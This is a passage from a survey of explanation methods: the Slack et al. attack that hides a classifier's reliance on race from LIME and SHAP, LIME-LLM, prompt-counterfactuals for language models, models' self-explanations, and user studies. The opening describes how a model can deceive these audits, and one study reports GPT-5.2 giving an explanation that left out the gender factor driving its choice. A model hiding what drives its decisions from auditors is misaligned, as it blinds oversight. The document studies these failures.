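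The table shows how often the attack moved the top importance from the sensitive feature to the harmless one.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | gender | 91% | 85% |

The combined model designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminatory one for every real row in the test data. The version designed to fool SHAP did so for 75% to 91% of the rows. The detector did not have to be perfect, since LIME was very vulnerable on COMPAS once the detector's F1 score exceeded 0.8.

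Slack and colleagues built these models to deceive, but the attack shows that LIME's output can depend entirely on inputs that a model will never receive in use. *SHLIME*, a 2025 follow-up, investigates how to defend against the attack.

A counterfactual could expose such a model if it stayed close enough to real data. A defendant's row with only the race changed would still resemble a real one, so the detector would probably classify it as real and the prediction would flip. But a search guided by the manipulated ranking would try the meaningless column first.

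### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear surrogate but fills the gaps in its perturbed texts. As in LIME, a row of ones and zeros marks which words stay. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, copies the words marked 1 exactly and replaces those marked 0, writing only one text per row.

An earlier method, LLiMe, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone all at once, so a surrogate can't separate their effects on the prediction. LIME-LLM keeps some words fixed to prevent this.

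It fills the gaps in two ways, and writes ten texts of each kind:

- *Neutral* texts should keep the original prediction. For these, the language model chooses alternatives that fit both the context and the predicted class.
- *Boundary* texts should change it. Here LIME-LLM prefers to mask words that already seem important, and the prompt forbids synonyms, because a language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor".

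The classifier then scores all 20 texts, and LIME-LLM fits the surrogate by solving

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{20} \pi(x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - w \cdot z_i\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where $z_i$ is the row of ones and zeros for text $x_i$, the coefficients $w$ are the importances, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated solutions. The weight $\pi$ is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and the other on meaning. Replacing a word with a near-synonym reduces the first but hardly affects the second.

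Twenty texts are few for this purpose, because a sentence with 20 words has 20 coefficients to estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty and on which words the method masked.

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM with BERT classifiers on 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). People had marked the words that justified each label, and the researchers measured how well the importances matched these marks. The score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

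| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three, ahead even of Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's internals. With only 50 texts per dataset, though, its lead of 0.016 on SST-2 is weak evidence of a real difference. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2 under a second measure, which depends more on whether the top-ranked words are marked ones. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them, so its score on that dataset is also hard to interpret.

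Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low scores to broken text that carries no signal, but a ranking without any signal would score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

One possible reason is that the LIME scores explain the wrong class. By default, LIME's software explains class 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable", while all the tested sentences were unacceptable. The same mistake on SST-2, where half the reviews were positive and half negative, would produce a score near 0.5, as in the table. This is only a guess, but until someone rules it out, the large improvement over LIME is not good evidence for using fluent text.

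Another problem is that the measure scores an explanation's agreement with people, which can differ from its agreement with the classifier. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, an accurate explanation would rank that word first and score lower for it. LIME-LLM may also have an advantage unrelated to the classifier, because its language model can recognize words that usually express sentiment, and the researchers refined its instructions using examples with marked words. Scrambling the classifier's weights and checking whether the importances change would test this.

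Switching the language model to Gemini 3 Flash made LIME-LLM slightly better on HateXplain (0.659) and worse on CoLA (0.544), while switching to GPT-4.1 made it worse on all three datasets. The combined similarity weight had the best average but was the best choice only on HateXplain.

Each LIME-LLM explanation took one call to Claude, about 23 seconds and roughly 2,650 tokens (words or word fragments). LLiMe needed about 24 calls and more than four minutes. LIME-LLM is therefore efficient for a method of its kind, but plain LIME needs no language model.

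### What a fluent substitute measures

Like the choice of baseline value, the choice of substitute affects a word's importance. The table shows how large this effect can be, using invented scores for the review "The food was cheap and tasty". It covers every combination of the two adjectives, first with deletions, then with the two kinds of substitute used in LIME-LLM.

| Words kept | Deletion | Neutral substitutes | Boundary substitutes |
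|---|---|---|---|
| both | "cheap and tasty": 0.90 | "cheap and tasty": 0.90 | "cheap and tasty": 0.90 |
| "cheap" | "cheap and": 0.60 | "cheap and filling": 0.85 | "cheap and bland": 0.15 |
| "tasty" | "and tasty": 0.92 | "fresh and tasty": 0.95 | "overpriced and tasty": 0.40 |
| neither | "and": 0.50 | "fresh and filling": 0.90 | "overpriced and bland": 0.05 |
| **Importance of "cheap"** | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
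| **Importance of "tasty"** | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The importances are the coefficients of a linear surrogate that weights all four versions equally. The classifier is the same in every column, yet "cheap" can look irrelevant, slightly harmful or quite important, because it is a clear advantage over "overpriced" but not over "fresh".

In the neutral column, even "tasty" seems to contribute almost nothing, because the language model was told which prediction to preserve and chose words that keep the score high. LIME-LLM uses equal numbers of both kinds, which in this example would give 0.125 for "cheap" and 0.30 for "tasty". These values depend on the mix of the two kinds as well as on the classifier.

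Pham and colleagues found a more extreme case in the method of Kim and colleagues. That method masks a word, asks BERT for likely substitutes and averages the classifier's output over them, giving each substitute $w$ its probability $p(w)$:

$$\sum_w p(w)\, f(x \text{ with } w \text{ in the gap})$$

The importance of the original word depends on the difference between $f(x)$ and this average. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the original sentence gets almost all the weight in the average. If the classifier's score were 0.95 and every other substitute reduced it to zero, the average would still be 0.93. "Stepping" gets an importance near zero because it is easy to guess, even if the classifier depends on it. When Pham and colleagues scrambled the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, the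 importance of such words stayed near zero.

They also found that which method won could depend on the test. Deletion did better when the test deleted the supposedly important words, and the method of Kim and colleagues did better when the test replaced them using BERT. In a fairer test, they removed the top-ranked words from all the texts, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. The fluent substitutes did no better on this test than deleting one word at a time.

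Substitutes did help LIME, which removes many words at once. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's most likely words, LIME's rankings consistently improved in the retraining tests but did not match human annotations any better. Fluent text thus seems most useful when the sentence would otherwise be missing half its words.

LIME-LLM partly avoids the "stepping stone" problem by forbidding synonyms in its boundary texts, but readers still can't tell from its coefficients which substitutes produced them. Displaying the texts would solve this without extra computation, since the classifier has already scored them. A reader who saw "overpriced and tasty" next to the coefficient for "cheap" would know what the comparison was and also have a counterfactual example.

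## Counterfactuals for language models: edited prompts and self-explanations

In MiCE and LIME-LLM, a language model writes altered inputs for another classifier. When the language model is itself the system being explained, it isn't obvious what counts as a flip, because the model returns free text that often differs between runs on the same prompt. The model can also answer questions about itself, so one can ask it for a counterfactual and check the answer.

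### Masking words in a prompt

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt the removal search of SEDC, which Provost helped to design. They pass each generated text to a classifier that looks for one property, such as toxicity. They run the language model $n$ times on the same prompt $S$ and combine the results into one score:

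$$\hat{p}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C\bigl(G_j(S)\bigr)$$

Here $G_j(S)$ is the $j$-th text and $C$ is the classifier's output for it. A flip now means the score crosses a threshold the user chooses. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is an irreducible set of words whose removal moves the score across the threshold.

In their first example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories for the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most had negative sentiment, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" from the prompt raised the average sentiment above zero, so the word is an explanation if the threshold is an average of zero. Many of the new stories were still negative, and a user who wanted almost no very negative stories would have needed a different explanation, or found none.

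Like SEDC, the search tries every word alone before trying combinations. It masks words with underscores to show the model that something is missing, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues applied the search to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI.

For political leaning, the models turned news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, center or right. The search used ten articles per version of a headline and a threshold of five right-leaning ones. For toxicity, the models continued the first 1,000 prompts of a public dataset, 100 times each. Most prompts never led to toxic text, so Goethals and colleagues kept those with the highest counts and set the threshold at 5 in 100. Three of the results were:

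| Prompt | Property | Model | Original count | Counts after masking one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" | right-leaning | OLMo | 8 in 10 | "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation": 0; "challenges", "to": 1 |
| A sentence about the media ending "every faux pas, every slip of the tongue or" | toxic | OLMo | 15 in 100 | "pas", "slip", "tongue": 3; "how", "When": 4 |
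| "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that" | toxic | Llama | 6 in 100 | "is", "the", "Bell", "of", "foreign": 0 |

Some of these words make sense as explanations. It is harder to see why "to" should make an article lean right, or why "of" should make a text toxic. Goethals and colleagues consider explanations most valuable in such cases, because nobody could have guessed them from the prompt. But we would also expect words like these if some of the differences were due to chance.

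### How large a fall could be chance?

One query is enough to tell whether a change flips a deterministic classifier's prediction. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so each count only estimates how often the model would produce such text in the long run. The table gives the probability of some results if masking has no effect.

| True rate | Result in new batches of 100 texts | Probability |
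|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | no toxic texts | 37% |
| 6 in 100 | at most 5 toxic texts | 44% |
| 8 in 100 | at most 3 toxic texts in one batch | 4% |
| 8 in 100 | at most 3 toxic texts in the lowest of 24 batches | 59% |

A fall from 1 in 100 to 0 is therefore no evidence of an effect. The true rate could easily be 2 or 3 in 100 even when the count is zero. A prompt that scores 6 has a good chance of dropping to the threshold if it is rerun without edits.

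The fall from 15 to 3 after masking "pas" is more convincing. If the masking had no effect, two batches of 100 would differ this much in this direction only about once in 400 comparisons. But the search tried all 24 words in the prompt, so the probability that at least one would produce such a fall by chance could be as high as about 6%.

Choosing the best of many removals also exaggerates the effect. Suppose masking any word of this prompt lowered the true rate from 15 to 8 in 100, perhaps because underscores make the text look less like ordinary writing. No word would then matter more than any other, but the lowest of the 24 counts would still average about 3, and the search would pick out whichever word happened to produce it. This explanation fits the result for "pas" as well as the idea that "pas" is special, especially since masking "how" or "When" had almost as large an effect.

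The original counts have the same problem in reverse, because Goethals and colleagues selected the prompts for their high scores. Some of those scores were probably high by chance and would have fallen on a second run. In the Tinker Bell prompt, masking any one of five words, which make up half of the prompt, reduced the count from 6 to 0. This suggests that the 6 was high by chance or that masking any word has an effect, so we can learn little about "of" from this result.

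The published counts come from the same samples that the search used to pick the words. The remedy is to run the original prompt and the chosen alteration again and report only the new counts. Masking other words for comparison would show how much of the fall comes from masking itself. Rare properties need far larger samples. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 texts for each version of the prompt.

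A formal test can separate the effect of a prompt change from ordinary variation between runs. The method in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) samples the same number of texts from the original and altered prompts and measures how similar they are. It then shuffles the texts between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces an equally large difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a version that also estimates the size of the shift. Both methods compare whole texts, so a significant result might reflect a change in topic rather than toxicity. Testing 24 words also requires a stricter significance threshold for each word.

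This noise affects feature importances for language models too. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the properties that justify Shapley values can fail when the model draws a new output for every query. For example, a word with no effect should get a value of zero, but the outputs with and without it will usually differ by chance, and the calculation attributes that difference to the word. Storing and reusing each output makes the calculation consistent, but the result then depends on one draw per query. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) repeated the same importance analysis ten times on a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?" The scores were almost identical for GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0046, but noticeably less consistent for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1.

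### Do the words matter in new prompts?

Headlines not used in the search provide better evidence. Goethals and colleagues listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. From more than 21,000 unused headlines, they took the 100 containing the most of these words and another 100 at random. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for the first group and 38.3% for the random group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008).

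So the explanations are informative, but this comparison does not show that the words themselves cause the leaning, because headlines with words such as "Trump" and "Netanyahu" also differ in subject from other headlines. Goethals and colleagues therefore replaced the 20 words in the first group with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", and the share fell to 31.4%. This tests the words more directly, since the subject stays the same. A third group with other words replaced would make the test stronger, because rewording a headline at all might change the articles.

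Their study of story prompts did include such a comparison, with whole sentences as the units. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself rather than from the choice of sentences. However, the random selection included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, which would have narrowed the gap.

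They also built new prompts around five words taken from the toxicity explanations. OLMo's output was toxic 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the five words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. With only 100 new prompts of each kind and large variation, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Like SEDC, the method explains little when a behavior is the system's default, because no removal will change the score if the model leans the same way whatever the prompt. For several headlines, all ten articles leaned right and the search returned nothing, which may mean that the cause lies in the model.

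### Asking the model where its decision would change

A search like this needs hundreds or thousands of outputs for a single prompt. Asking the model for its own counterfactual, called a *self-generated counterfactual*, takes much less computation. For example, suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor could ask what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough.

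Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are correct. They used seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The models made yes-or-no predictions from small artificial tables:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 rows);
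- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 rows);
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 rows).

Each table contained every combination of the allowed values, and each model classified every row. The researchers therefore knew each model's entire decision boundary and, for any row, could look up the nearest row that the model classified differently. The predictions did not need to be correct about real incomes or patients.

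After each prediction, they asked the model to revise the row so that its answer would have been the opposite. One prompt allowed any change. The other demanded the smallest change that would work, just across the model's "internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure it. For a row with $p$ features, the distance is

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range of feature } k}$$

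The *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original row minus the distance from that row to the nearest flip. In an invented example, a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest flip is at 4,000 square feet, a distance of 0.03. If a model proposes the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64. This counterfactual is valid, with an excess distance of about 0.62.

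| Dataset | Change requested | Valid, average of seven models | Excess distance | Valid, o3 | Excess distance, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any | 97% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income | smallest | 36% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | any | 96% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.42 |
| House prices | smallest | 20% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | any | 98% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | smallest | 27% | 0.02 | 32% | 0.02 |

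When any change was allowed, the models nearly always flipped their predictions, but they changed the input much more than necessary. To get a house classified as expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time, which is uninformative because the model would obviously call that house expensive. When the models had to find the smallest change that would flip a prediction, they usually changed too little to flip it. They found a smallest flipping change in 15% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

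The small excess distances under the second prompt look better than they are because they include only valid answers, and a small change is most likely to be valid when the original row is already close to the boundary. The measure also doesn't account for how close the invalid answers came to the boundary. A blood pressure that misses the boundary by one step is less misleading than one that misses it by five, but both count as invalid.

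Mayne and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the failures. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and found that 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main cause. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for the reasoning models, since o3 was right every time it had to pick the closest of four houses. Rewording the request for a counterfactual in 20 ways didn't help Llama.

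Mayne and colleagues examined 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1. In these traces, the model calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each revised row in a new conversation, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that training does not push models to learn how they would behave in other contexts.

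The seven tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages may be out of date. However, the more generally capable models among the seven did not clearly do better.

### The check needs a new conversation

A counterfactual can pass its check for the wrong reason if the request that produced it is still in the model's context. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) shows how much this matters, using seven open models and six datasets, including school math problems that a model had to revise so that the answer became a given number.

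One problem described a box whose weight went from 2 pounds to 16 in several steps. Llama solved it correctly, then had to revise it to make the answer 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. Llama answered 26 when given the revised problem in a new conversation, so the counterfactual was mathematically wrong and also failed to predict Llama's behavior.

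When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, the models agreed with their own revisions of the math problems much more often. The share of valid counterfactuals rose from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B and from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B. The problems were the same with and without the conversation, so the models were probably repeating the requested number. On some other datasets, including the conversation made agreement less common.

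### Naming the important words first

A language model can also combine the two kinds of explanation by first naming the words that mattered and then changing them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two simpler prompts, using ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether a paragraph implies a given statement.

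The researchers used three prompts to ask the model for a minimal edit that would change the label. The basic prompt included the text and its predicted label. With the chat-history prompt, they asked for the edit in the same conversation as the prediction. With the rationale-guided prompt, they first asked for a list of the words that caused the label, then told the model to change only words on that list. In their illustration, the model lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage" for a negative review and replaces "dull, predictable" with "engaging, enjoyable".

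Kalyvas and colleagues then had the model classify each edited text again. They measured closeness as 1 minus the normalised edit distance, so an unchanged text scores 1. People had marked the passages that justified each correct label, and the overlap score is the share of edits that fall inside those passages. Averaging the published results over all ten models and both tasks gives:

| Prompt | Predictions flipped | Closeness | Overlap with human evidence |
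|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chat history | 65% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Naming the words first made the edits smaller and moved them towards the marked passages. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the edits less faithful, meaning less likely to flip the prediction. This holds against the chat-history prompt but not against the basic one. The rationale-guided prompt flipped more predictions than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and fewer in nine. It flipped fewer for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

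Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found mixed effects from asking models to identify the important words first. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 90% to 47% on a set of hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. For Mistral Small, it rose from 0% to more than 70% on the math problems, but the higher figure is doubtful. The same model's share was 1% with the earlier conversation in its context, while every other model did better with the conversation than without it, so the two figures may have been swapped.

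Size mattered much more than the prompt in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues. On film reviews, the share of flipped predictions, averaged over the three prompts, rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Part of this may reflect how well the models classify, since a tiny model that labels almost every review positive can't flip its prediction, however good its edit is. The models tested by Mayne and colleagues all had at least 27 billion parameters where the size is known, which may be why they saw no such trend.

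Both studies' results fit a model that can identify which way to change an input to flip its prediction, but not how far, even though large models in the newer study flipped most predictions with edits that were meant to be minimal. Closeness measures how much of the text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review is a short edit with a large effect, more like proposing the biggest house than adding a few square feet. A model can make that edit if it can recognize praise. For the tables, it had to identify the age or blood pressure at which its own answer would change.

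### Checking a list of words

A self-generated counterfactual is a claim about how the model will respond to a particular input. One can check it by giving the model that input in a new conversation and seeing whether the answer changes, repeating the query if the answers vary. This check catches false claims, but finding out whether a smaller change would have been enough requires a search.

If a model lists "dull" and "predictable" as the words that led to its verdict, the list doesn't specify what the verdict would be without them, or whether they were necessary or sufficient for it. If we test this by replacing the words, the result may depend on the replacements, as it may with importance scores.

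Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, discuss how to interpret the usual test of an explanation, in which researchers remove the words listed as important and run the model again. The list may be right even if the answer stays the same, because language models sometimes predict a sentiment from prior knowledge after all the words that express it are gone. If the answer changes, the cause may be the odd look of the edited text, since even a missing comma can alter a model's output.

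Herrewijnen and colleagues extend some of these doubts to counterfactuals. A model may recognise patterns in text it wrote, so the text could pass the test for reasons unrelated to the supposed explanation. This is unlikely with the tables used by Mayne and colleagues, because the model can choose only the values.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

A reader can check a written explanation in a similar way, by using it to predict the model's answers to new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They gave each model a description of, say, a patient, and recorded its answer and explanation. They then picked another row from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features.

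Five other language models predicted the answer for the second row, once without the explanation and once with it. The benefit of the explanation is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of rows, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors on average, depending on the model.

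This is compatible with the poor results on decision boundaries. An explanation that mentions a patient's age helps to predict how the model will answer for a much older patient, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its answer would change.

Most of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, so much of the benefit did not come from self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and borrowed ones removed 31.7%. A model's own explanation had a small advantage in all five families, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

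Some explanations were misleading. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The swapped version is a counterfactual example, and it showed that the choice depended on gender, a factor the explanation had left out.

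Random variation explains only part of the remaining errors. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always predicted each model's most likely answer would have removed 77.8% of the errors for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real predictors, given the models' own explanations, removed about 35% for each.

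## Experiments on what people learn from each kind of explanation

The predictors in the last of these experiments were language models. Researchers have also run tests with people, measuring three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- whether people can predict the model's output;
- whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*;
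- whether they like the explanation.

An explanation can improve people's opinions of an AI system, or their ability to predict its output, without improving the decisions they make with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that neither opinions of a system nor results on artificial tasks, such as predicting its output, predicted how well people made actual decisions with it.

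### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, a participant studies 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicts its output for new inputs. The participant then studies the same 16 examples with explanations and predicts the same outputs again. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the input. The participant predicts the output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Wu and colleagues gave the 13 students in their Polyjuice study a similar task.

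Half of the altered copies changed the model's prediction, and half of the original predictions were wrong, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. 32 undergraduates took 39 tests, each covering one explanation method and using either film reviews or rows from the Adult income data. The Decision Boundary method shows a counterfactual, the sequence of edits that leads to it, and the model's score after each edit. The Composite method shows LIME's feature importances and a counterfactual, plus a rule and a similar example from two other methods.

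The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| | Table rows | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
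| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on table rows shows a clear improvement, and even that is uncertain. Counting the two other methods, Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and found two significant results, where one would be expected by chance. LIME leads Decision Boundary on table rows by 6 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 13 points either way, so the experiment can't show which is better. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because no group repeated the test without explanations.

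One film review shows why a counterfactual may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Decision Boundary showed that the label would become negative if "sappy" replaced "bittersweet", "link" replaced "form" and "unique" replaced "rich". Participants had to predict the model's label for a copy in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". The model labelled this copy negative too, but participants could not tell from the counterfactual whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy". LIME was no better, since it gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04. After seeing an explanation, participants got 7 of 13 answers right.

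A larger experiment also found no improvement in prediction. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got importance scores, one got counterfactuals with exact values, and one got *interval* counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, much as LORE's rules do. After this practice, participants predicted the model's estimates for new houses without any help. The groups did not differ significantly.

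The results were better for image classification in *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), an experiment with about 130 participants. Some saw counterfactuals and others saw *alterfactuals*, in which features that are irrelevant to the classifier change and the prediction stays the same. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. People with alterfactuals predicted the classifier's output better than those with no explanation, by 0.79 standard deviations, and better than those with counterfactuals, by 0.51. People with both kinds did better than those with counterfactuals alone, by 0.69. However, the groups did not differ significantly when asked which features mattered to the classifier. Like Polyjuice's sentence about a suicidal friend, an alterfactual can show readers that a change they expected to matter doesn't.

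Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, used counterfactuals to explain how confident a model was, and found that these explanations improved both understanding and trust. Röber and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which counterfactuals improved people's task performance and three that could not confirm such an improvement, with one study appearing on both lists.

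### Relying on the model only when it is right

Someone who uses a model's advice may not need to predict its output, because the output is already on the screen. They need to know whether to accept it. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. The model's prediction came with one of five things:

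- no explanation;
- feature importance;
- feature contribution, which shows how far each feature pushed this prediction one way or the other;
- the most similar past cases (nearest neighbours);
- counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: a better understanding of the model, more awareness of its uncertainty, and trust that matched its performance. The effects depended on how much people knew about the subject. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Many of the explanations had none of the three benefits in the forest task. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that a follow-up by Wang and Yin found that feature contributions provided more of these benefits than other explanations when people had some knowledge of the subject.

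Cau and Spano ran an experiment with 288 people, who accepted or rejected eight loan applications after practising on eight others. Some had no AI help, and some saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups also saw an explanation: a SHAP chart, three DiCE counterfactuals, similar applications or a rule. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

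SHAP raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 40% (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals by 48% (p = 0.015), but neither result met the threshold of p < 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set in advance. In a further analysis, they separated the cases by whether the AI was right. Counterfactuals had an effect of 0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. This form of analysis suggests that 0.87 is the effect when the AI was wrong. If so, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

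Cau and Spano instead interpret their results as showing that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions. The effect of counterfactuals on reliance was 0.98 higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. But this gap would also appear if counterfactuals made people rely less on wrong predictions and didn't change their reliance on correct ones, which fits the accuracy results better. Either change would be appropriate reliance. They did this analysis after their main tests, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

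Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, found a similar pattern with 559 people and real defendants from the COMPAS data. Participants estimated the risk that each of 30 defendants would reoffend. For each group $t$, the researchers calculated

$$\text{gain}_t = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

where $S_t$ is the group's accuracy score, $S_B$ is the score of people without the model's help and $S_R$ is the model's own score. A gain of 1 would mean that people did as well as the model.

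| Shown with the model's risk score | Gain |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.56 |
| SHAP, all features | 0.54 |
| SHAP, top feature in each direction | 0.47 |
| Three counterfactuals, any feature can change | 0.45 |
| Three counterfactuals, only three features can change | 0.38 |

No explanation produced a significant improvement over showing the score alone. But when the model was wrong, people who saw counterfactuals that could change any feature did better than those who saw only the score, and no other explanation had this effect. Since these counterfactuals produced no higher gain overall, the people who saw them may also have moved away from the model's score when it was right.

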